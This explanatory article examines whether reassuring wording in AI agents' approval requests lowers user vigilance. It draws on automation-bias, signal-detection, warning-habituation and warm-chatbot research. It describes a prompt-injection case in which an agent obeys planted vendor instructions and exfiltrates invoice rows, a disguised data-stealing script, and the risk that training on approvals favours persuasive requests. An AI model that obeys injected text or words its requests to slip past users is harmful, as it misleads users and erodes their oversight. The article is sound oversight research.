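# Reassurance language from AI agents and its effect on user vigilance

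## What reassurance language is and how vigilance is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending email, running commands on a computer or spending money. Before taking an action with outside consequences, many agents pause and send an approval request, which asks the user to allow or deny the action. This request is often the last chance for a person to stop a mistake. Reassurance language is wording that makes the action seem safe, routine or justified without giving the user a way to check. It may lower users' vigilance, which is how closely they examine requests. Researchers can measure vigilance by observing what users inspect and which risky actions they stop.

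Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this case to show how an innocent-looking request can go wrong. Partway through the job the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Then it asks to send the file. The scenario is theirs; the two wordings here are invented. A bare request might read:

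> Send report.csv to the external auditor. Allow or deny?

With reassurance added, it might read:

> Nearly done! I'd just like to send report.csv to the auditor so they have everything they need for the review. You approved an email to the same address this morning. Shall I go ahead?

"Nearly done!" and "just" give the request a friendly tone. The clause about the auditor's needs is a rationale note, a short reason the agent attaches to its request. The sentence about this morning is an earlier-approval reminder. All of it may be true, but the user learns nothing from it about what is in the file, which is what the decision depends on. Sending the file is a risky action, meaning one that could cause serious or irreversible harm or that goes beyond what the user asked for. Both apply here because the user ruled out the raw rows and nobody can recall them once they are sent.

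An approval request might include the line "report.csv contains raw invoice rows; you asked for summary totals only", with a link to the file so that a user who doubts the line can check it. Hossain and colleagues make this a design principle. They say every claim on the approval screen should link to the recorded events that support it, and the screen should show where evidence is missing. In their system, a separate monitor records the agent's actual calls, so the screen does not depend on the agent's account.

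Truth is therefore a poor test for telling reassurance from information. An attentive user can catch a false statement when the relevant log entry appears beside it, but must take even a true statement on trust when no evidence comes with it. The reminder of an earlier approval is reassurance on its own, and becomes information once it shows which email the user approved and what was attached to it. The time and effort needed to check also matter, since few people will follow a link into hundreds of log entries.

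Removing the friendly words from a request does not make it informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents handle files, attributes 31 of the 290 reports it examined to approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A study of reassurance must therefore keep the facts in the request constant and vary only the reassuring language. If the friendly version also leaves out the recipient's name, a rise in approvals could come from either change.

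### Automation bias and complacency

The worry that people stop checking machines is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process plants where engineers had automated the controls because the system did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to make sure it was working. Bainbridge drew on laboratory research in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She argued that operators also monitor a system poorly after it has run acceptably for a long time. Plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and clicking "allow" demands even less than copying a number.

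Two terms in this research come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They called overreliance on automation "misuse" and traced monitoring failures and biased decisions to it. They called neglect of useful automation "disuse" and found that false alarms commonly cause it. For agents, overreliance means accepting an output or a request that is wrong. Both faults have counterparts in approval requests, where a user can approve whatever the agent proposes, or can become so tired of requests about harmless actions that the requests no longer serve any purpose.

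Overreliance can come about through complacency or automation bias. Complacency is insufficient checking of a system that usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and practice does not eliminate it. Both affect experts as well as novices. A bad approval is closest to a commission error, because the user goes along with something the agent proposed.

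The effect can be large. In a classic experiment described in *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka had 80 students work through eight simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These participants knew that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong.

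The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while participants without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and participants followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. Participants who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The aid still raised the overall score, from 83.68 correct responses to 88.67, because it was right most of the time. The overall score therefore doesn't show the new errors that came with the aid.

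A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students, tested wording. Half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation from the aid. This made no difference to their errors, and neither did telling participants beforehand that they must verify. Participants explicitly trained about omission and commission errors followed 2.59 of six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. Parasuraman and Manzey's verdict that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias therefore needs careful reading, because Skitka's training did reduce commission errors, though many remained.

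Results from a simulated cockpit plausibly carry over to a person approving an agent's email, but how far they do is unknown until researchers test it on agents. Users of agents might check less often than Skitka's participants because checking takes more effort. The participants could check the aid by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate, and many did not, while the user with report.csv has to open a file and perhaps reconstruct several earlier steps. But users of agents might also check more often because they have more time. The participants were steering continuously and had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, whereas an approval request usually waits.

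Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that findings from other settings also apply to AI agents. They point out that an agent's user has to do their own work while overseeing the agent, and that repeated requests for approval cause "approval fatigue". They also suggest how reassurance might spread without anyone intending it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from aviation, medicine and chatbots. It does not test whether this feedback loop occurs in agents.

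The available experiments on agents' approval requests mostly vary something other than reassurance. Hossain and colleagues changed how much evidence reviewers saw and how the screen arranged it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared approval of every action with automated review by a model and with standing rules, which users set in advance to allow, block or ask about a type of action. Its participants all saw the same descriptions of the actions. Neither experiment shows how a friendly sentence affects a user's judgement. The evidence for automation bias comes from simulators and control rooms, and applying it to reassurance in approval requests is still an inference.

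### Why approval rates mislead

How often users click "allow" is a poor measure of vigilance. A user who approves 95% of requests may be inattentive or may have a good agent, and the log would look the same in either case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use agents, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

A better measure is the unsafe approval rate, the share of risky actions that users approve. A lower rate means users stop more risky actions, but a user can reach zero by denying everything, which takes no vigilance. Hossain and colleagues therefore pair this rate with the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless, authorised actions that users approve. Someone who denies everything scores zero on both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI advice,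 similarly defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Measuring approval of both unsafe and legitimate requests proved useful in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, in which eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, six of them harmful. With a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones. With an interface that stated the combined consequence of the agent's steps and linked it to the evidence, they approved 24.2% and 85.8%. Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more evidence. Unsafe approvals were an adjusted 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence-based interface than with a plain chronological log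 containing the same facts, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviewers also rejected somewhat more legitimate requests with the consequence-based interface, 17 of 120 compared with 10 of 120 with the conventional prompt.

Both rates depend on someone deciding beforehand which actions are legitimate, which can be difficult. In the experiment on permission policies, seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Booking an airport ride counted as required because the task called for it, but a participant might reasonably want the agent to ask first. Denying the booking would then look like an error by the task's standard, even though it matched the participant's preferences.

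### Telling risky actions apart, and being ready to deny

Even when both rates are measured, a rise in unsafe approvals has two possible explanations. Users may have become worse at recognising risky actions, or they may recognise them as well as before but need stronger suspicion before they reject one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for studying how well people catch the errors of AI systems.

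The theory starts from the idea that every request leaves the user with some degree of suspicion. Risky requests arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some harmless requests look odd and some harmful ones look ordinary. The user denies a request when suspicion passes a certain threshold. Let H be the share of risky actions that the user denies, and F the share of harmless actions that the user denies. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

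d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by risky requests and by harmless ones. When d′ is zero, the user cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point between the two groups. The user leans towards approval when c is positive and towards denial when it is negative. The unsafe approval rate is 1 − H, and the legitimate approval rate is 1 − F.

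In an invented example, a user denies 60% of risky actions and 10% of harmless ones when the requests contain no reassurance. When the same requests include reassurance, the user denies 40% of the risky actions and 4% of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare requests | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 40% | 90% |
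| With reassurance | −0.25 | −1.75 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 60% | 96% |

Sensitivity is about 1.5 in both rows, but the criterion has nearly doubled, from about 0.5 to 1.0. This user distinguishes risky actions from harmless ones about as well as before, but is now more willing to approve both.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of vigilance because it can rise while users stop fewer risky actions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests are risky. Without reassurance, a user stops 30 of those and wrongly denies 95 harmless ones, making 885 correct decisions. With reassurance, the user stops only 20 and wrongly denies 38, making 932 correct decisions. Accuracy has improved, but the user now approves 30 risky actions instead of 20. Whether that is worse overall depends on the stakes, but it plainly is if a wrong denial causes a minute's delay and a wrong approval sends confidential data to a stranger.

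*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a similar effect in real people, though with AI decision support rather than agents. It compared systems that recommend a conclusion with systems that help users weigh hypotheses. Overall accuracy was similar, but users who were given recommendations needed less evidence to confirm a suspect.

Applying the same formulas to the pooled counts from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a d′ of 1.26 and a c of 0.75 for the conventional prompt, and a d′ of 1.77 and a c of 0.19 for the consequence-based interface. Reviewers using the consequence-based interface were better at spotting harmful requests and also more inclined to refuse. If only their inclination to refuse had changed, the unsafe approval rate would still have dropped from 55% to about 33%, but legitimate approvals would have fallen to around 79%. The gain in sensitivity explains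 the rest of the drop in unsafe approvals and why legitimate approvals stayed at 85.8%.

Quality-control inspectors in factories often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, which calls for different remedies from a loss of sensitivity. When an AI agent requests approval, reassurance that accompanies risky and harmless actions alike gives users no information about which is which, so it cannot by itself improve their sensitivity. It can raise their threshold for denying a request, and it can also lower their sensitivity if it persuades them not to open a file that would have revealed the problem. Information that users can check can help them tell risky actions from harmless ones.

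The measure d′ is strictly independent of the user's leaning only if suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for risky and harmless requests, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider this equal-width assumption especially doubtful in some tasks. Researchers can test it by having users rate how risky each action seems, but not from allow-or-deny choices alone. A participant who judges six harmless requests and denies none has an F of zero, for which z is minus infinity. One common correction adds half a denial to the count and one request to the total, turning 0 out of 6 into 0.5 out of 7, or about 7%. Pooling everyone's decisions also avoids the infinity, but it suits only people with similar sensitivity and similar leanings, so the figures computed above for Hossain and colleagues' reviewers are rough. Half of the requests those reviewers saw were also harmful, and a person who meets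 one harmful request in a hundred may settle on a quite different threshold.

Decisions also need to be read alongside what users looked at. Review time is a crude measure of this. Reviewers in the same study took a median of 38.6 seconds with the chronological log and 33.2 seconds with the consequence-based interface, yet the faster group approved fewer unsafe requests. A record of which files and log entries people opened is a closer measure of vigilance. If reassurance leaves that record unchanged while c rises, users are seeing the same evidence but are more willing to approve the agent's requests. If users open fewer files and entries and d′ falls, they are checking less and have become worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

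## How closely people check agents' requests

Reassurance language can only reduce vigilance that people already have. Most of the evidence on how closely people check agents' requests comes from programmers, whose agents may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day.

The most direct measurement appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the company's coding agent would stop asking most users to approve each action. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The other 910 approved it, which makes an unsafe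 approval rate of 86.4%. (Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.)

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the command. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

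Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), regardless of session length. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and rejected six that it allowed.

There are good reasons to think that 13.6% is too low for ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and older research on browser warnings suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment in which 53% of all participants clicked past a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another experiment it describes, more than 40% of participants said that the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there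 or wanted to finish the task. Both motives could apply to paid testers. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was watching, and the command was blatant. A real user at the end of a working day may face a much less obvious one.

Anthropic published the result to justify replacing approval requests with its own automated check. The post doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the experiment, so nobody can calculate d′ for either. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, commented on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asks for independent confirmation of the company's further claims about resisting planted instructions.

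Such a low refusal rate makes the effect of wording hard to study. If a reassuring sentence cut refusals from 13.6% to 10%, a researcher would need about 1,250 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, assuming each person saw one dangerous command. The total for two wordings, about 2,500, is more than twice the number of people Anthropic hired. Late in a session, only one person in 20 refuses, so reassurance can't reduce scrutiny much further. Any effect should be easier to find early in a session, or in decisions that people still examine.

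### What users still examine

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code ordinarily approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the 97% alone. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that users check commands less carefully, because they may reject a plan when they would rather do the job another way, and a plan may contain more to disagree with than a single command. Still, users who reject this many plans must be reading many of them.

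*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found a similar split within individuals. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Careful code review can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

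Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This is only an association, and heavy users of agents might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, some of whom may not know how closely they check.

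Some users no longer check requests at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off. Many users also store rules that allow whole classes of command. In 80 of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user's agent was running without approvals. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of requests per session that users would otherwise have had to answer. The wording of a request cannot affect a user's decision about an action if the user never sees the request.

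### When people expect a threat

People catch far more threats when they know something is wrong. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reported results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed one threat in three, over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, whereas Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven.

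About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew that threats were coming. Signal detection theory predicts that this alone would change how many they caught. If a user wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a wrong approval exactly as bad as a wrong denial, the best threshold is:

c = ln(harmless requests ÷ risky requests) / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If one request in three is risky, there are two harmless requests for every risky one, so a hypothetical user with a d′ of 1.5 has a c of 0.46 and catches 61% of the risky requests. If one request in 20 is risky, c rises to 1.96 and the same user catches 11%. The user is equally good at telling risky requests from harmless ones in both cases, yet the catch rates are about as far apart as those in the game and in Anthropic's study. Treating a wrong approval as the worse mistake would raise both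 catch rates, but the user would still catch a smaller share of threats when they are rare.

A player who knows that the next command may be an attack also has more reason to examine it than a developer who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row. The calculation above leaves out this difference because it holds d′ constant.

The two studies also used different commands. In the game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, like reading stored passwords. If the "clearly dangerous" commands in Anthropic's study were mostly of the first kind, the real gap between the two groups is wider than the overall figures show. Unlike the testers, the players had chosen to play a game about catching rogue agents, and they lost points for mistakes.

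Players' suspicion also led them to block harmless commands. They refused a routine command to clear out old build files 45% of the time. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Another 7% approved every command.

The threat that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of them approved. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the log just above the request showed the script's full text. Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Wauters suggests that players didn't read the log closely. The familiar command name seems to have made the action look routine, much as reassurance language might. Time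 pressure probably contributed, and the game did not test the same script under an unfamiliar name.

People don't always become suspicious when a high share of requests are bad. In the experiment on permission policies, actions that went beyond the task made up a slightly larger share than threats did in the game. Yet people explicitly approved most of those actions, according to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, perhaps because many weren't looking for that kind of problem.

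Neither 13.6% nor 66% is an estimate of the share of dangerous requests that users catch in real life. Anthropic's test was closer to ordinary conditions because the dangerous command was rare and unexpected, though most users will encounter such commands even less often than the testers did.

### Habituation

Misses in the game also fell early in a session and then rose towards the end, although players may have been rushing as the clock ran out. Both this rise and the decline among Anthropic's testers resemble habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message as they see it repeatedly. Researchers have studied habituation to computer security warnings for years.

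*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual account of habituation. The first time people see a message, the brain forms a model of it. When another message appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model and suppresses the response if the two match. Habituation is therefore different from deciding that requests are usually safe, and from ordinary tiredness. The account also implies that changing how a message looks should draw attention again, because the message no longer matches the model.

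Early signs came from Android phones, which in 2012 showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues watched 24 people install an app. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and the other ten didn't know it was there. Three of those who knew about the list but didn't look said they used to read it and had stopped. That fits habituation, since about 90% of apps triggered a warning. Habituation is a less natural explanation for the people who had never noticed the list.

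A year later, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users heeded the warnings more often than security experts expected. They clicked through between 9% and 23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, but 70.2% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity. The rate for Firefox's equivalent was 33.0%. Akhawe and Felt thought part of the gap might be because Chrome repeated its warning on every visit, whereas Firefox remembered the sites a user had decided to trust.

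There was a clearer sign of habituation within Chrome. The most common certificate error accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, often in under two seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6%, and users clicked through those warnings 57.4% of the time, and more slowly. This pattern is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it, because users may have had good reasons for treating the errors differently.

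In the same data, users clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and none of the Firefox users opened "Technical Details". A fact that should decide whether a user approves an agent's request therefore needs to be in the request itself, not behind a link.

Brain imaging has provided direct evidence of habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people as they viewed repeated security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply on the second viewing and fell further after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. However, a brain scan doesn't show whether a person would go on to make a bad decision.

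In a longer study of habituation, Vance and colleagues found that people's attention to warnings fell over a five-day working week, despite partly recovering between one day and the next. They also ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own devices and saw warnings about risky permissions, such as permission to record audio at any time. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications*, an account from the researchers' business school, BYU Marriott, people who saw a warning that always looked the same heeded it 55% of the time by the end, compared with 76% for those whose warnings varied in appearance.

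It is uncertain how far this carries over to agents. Vance and colleagues criticised earlier laboratory studies for showing people far more warnings in a short session than they would see in normal life, but someone supervising a coding agent may see 50 requests in an afternoon. Unlike browser warnings, which repeat almost word for word, approval requests also change in content each time. This variation may do little to keep people attentive if they habituate to the familiar box with its "allow" button. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its message changed.

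Anthropic's experiment was similar in form, with a new message in a familiar box. Habituation is a plausible reason for the fall from 17% to 5%, but boredom and growing trust in the agent are too, and the published figures don't distinguish between them. Habituation would matter for reassurance because users may soon stop noticing a phrase like "Nearly done!" if an agent opens every request with it, and the phrase would then lose whatever effect it had. The phrase might also speed up habituation to all the requests by making them look more alike. The security-warning studies did not test either possibility.

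### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

Users who check an agent's work often can't tell whether they have checked it well enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to run a set of automated checks on each solution and pass them before submitting it. According to the instructions, these checks covered only basic functionality.

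The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automated checks did not catch. In the remaining two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants readily spotted these failures, but this took no vigilance because they could not hand in the work until the checks passed. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

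Participants failed to fix 43 defects. In 34 of those cases (79%), they handed in the solution with a confidence rating of four or five out of five that it met every requirement. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Success ranged from one participant in 12 on the hardest task to nine in 12 on the easiest, but average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50.

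In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants did more than the compulsory checks, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. One task asked for a billing function, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily expose this. A participant had to think of testing a charge together with an equal refund, which should come to zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

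Participants' confidence differed from their sense of having been thorough. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. People apparently had some idea of when they were checking more than usual, but little idea of whether it was enough. Between the two halves of the study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may explain some of that improvement.

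Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

The study concerns finished code, so it is only indirect evidence about approval requests. The tasks were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant said the stakes felt too low to deserve much effort. But the passing checks resembled reassurance in that they were accurate about what they tested, and some participants took them to mean more than they did. "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct," one said of the test cases and the automated checks.

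A visible failure may restore vigilance for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people provided those 11 cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, one correct task may be enough to undo the caution produced by an agent's last mistake.

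## Friendly tone and polite wording

A friendly tone might make users less careful, as one correct task may, even when the agent has not yet done anything correctly. A phrase like "Nearly done!" may make the user less likely to question the action that needs approval. The evidence comes mainly from experiments that compared warm with neutral chatbots, and some comes from consent dialogs, the boxes in which software or a website asks for agreement. None of the experiments described here changed the tone of an agent's approval request, so their results apply to agents only by inference.

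### Why warmth might lower scrutiny

According to the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology, people judge others by their warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend). In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) apply the idea of warmth to language models, defining it as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer positive intent. They associate it with expressions of empathy, informal language, words like "we", and validation of what the user has said. They also cite research showing that people judge AI systems by their warmth, much as they judge each other.

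Even a well-meaning assistant can attach the wrong file, so its good intentions are not evidence of what report.csv contains. Warmth would lower scrutiny if users relied on a general impression of friendliness instead of evidence about the file.

Warmth may also make an action seem less dangerous. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people perceived less risk when a chatbot was warmer. A user who is less suspicious of every request will deny fewer of them, which would raise the criterion, c.

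Refusing may also feel awkward. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people soften difficult truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships. A user who carries these habits over to software may find "Shall I go ahead?" harder to refuse than "Allow or deny?". This explanation is more speculative, and the two chatbot experiments described next don't test it, because their participants recorded decisions on a survey page and never had to tell the chatbot no.

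Warmth could also make people more careful, because praise can look like an attempt to win them over and emojis can look unprofessional. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites research in which emoticons in formal settings made the sender seem less competent but no warmer.

### Two experiments with warm chatbots

The same three researchers ran both experiments. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The page already showed a chatbot's answer to each question, and about half of these answers were right. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they opened.

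The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. To keep the content the same, they had a model rewrite the neutral answers in a warm style. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", included emotional words and emojis, and closed with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer roughly doubled when the chatbot was warm (0.72 in log-odds, p = 0.030). The 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.9 times the odds, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. For an otherwise average participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong, the estimates imply that the chance of accepting a wrong answer rose from about 35% to about 53%.

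Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because the effect was statistically significant only for those. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large, at 0.66 (p = 0.057), so there is little reason to think that warmth worked differently in the two cases. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion make this easier to see. If disagreeing with the chatbot counts as a denial, the estimates for the same average participant give:

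| Chatbot | Agreement when it was wrong | Agreement when it was right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35% | 75% | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Warm | 53% | 85% | 0.98 | 0.56 |

This participant tells right answers from wrong ones about equally well with either chatbot, but agrees more readily with the warm one. This is the expected pattern if warmth makes people more reluctant to say no. The figures are rough because they combine two separate statistical models, and neither estimate is precise.

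Warmth had no detectable effect on checking. Checking depended mostly on the person: 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 opened none, and those who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to open any. However, the estimate for ordinary websites is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Warmth could have cut the odds of a visit by 90% or tripled them.

The main result also calls for caution. Warmth had a significant effect in only one of the eight main statistical models that tested it. That model controlled for participants' confidence in their own answers and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants gave both ratings after seeing the chatbot's answer, so warmth may have influenced the ratings. If it did, controlling for them could have distorted the estimated effect.

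When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the answers, only seven mentioned warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against, including one who called the chatbot "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". If tone influenced the others, they didn't notice or didn't think it worth mentioning. Asking users whether friendly wording affects them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour.

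The second experiment found no such effect on decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in the United Kingdom read about an invented city planning an automatic flood barrier. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. After talking to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, they made both judgements again.

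The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its tone was either warm or neutral, and its explanations were either general or tailored to the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The neutral assistant with general explanations was the most persuasive. It lowered confidence in the experts by an adjusted average of 11.8 points, compared with 4.0 points for the warm assistant with general explanations. The difference of 7.7 points has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 14.3.

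With tailored explanations, the direction reversed, and the warm assistant lowered confidence by 4.0 points more than the neutral one, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth reduced persuasion by only 1.9 points (p = 0.43), so the experiment doesn't show that warmth makes chatbots less persuasive in general.

Participants' decisions hardly differed between the neutral and warm assistants. Of those who had first sided with the experts and approved the budget, 80 of the 140 who talked to a neutral assistant (57%) switched to rejecting it, as did 86 of the 151 who talked to a warm one (also 57%). With groups of this size, the true difference could still be as large as about 11 percentage points in either direction. Some participants might have switched without talking to an assistant, since the experiment had no group that decided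 twice without one.

### Why the results might differ

Both experiments used praise and emojis to make the chatbot warm, so the method is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the warm chatbot 0.88 points warmer than the neutral one in the quiz experiment and 0.92 points warmer in the budget experiment.

However, the same style may suit a trivia question better than a public budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which could help when people want to make an accurate judgement. Participants rated the neutral assistant with general explanations highest for honesty and integrity, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The warm answers were also easier to read. The effect of warmth on confidence was no longer significant after controlling for readability, but warmth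 and readability changed together, so these data can't separate their effects.

Another difference is that quiz participants were looking for facts they could check, whereas participants in the budget experiment had nothing to look up and faced no personal consequences for a bad decision. The researchers had chosen quiz questions on which sources tend to conflict, and they think warmth swayed participants who were unsure which source to believe. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit the quiz results especially well. Other sources should have contradicted the chatbot less often when it was right, so warmth should have mattered less then, yet its estimated effect was almost the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

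The chatbots also had different roles, with the quiz chatbot answering a question and the budget assistant arguing a case against experts. People may be quicker to see praise as a tactic when it comes with an argument.

The two results may not conflict. A small increase in agreement would fit the decisions in both experiments. Both also compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one that people already found fairly warm, with average ratings of 4.78 and 4.49 on a 7-point scale whose midpoint is 4. Neither experiment included a blunt chatbot, and participants saw nothing as blunt as a bare "Allow or deny?"

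An approval request is more like the quiz in that the user can make a real mistake, and there is often evidence that would reveal it. But it also resembles the budget experiment, because the user has to respond to a system that favours a particular outcome.

### When a friendly style changes the content

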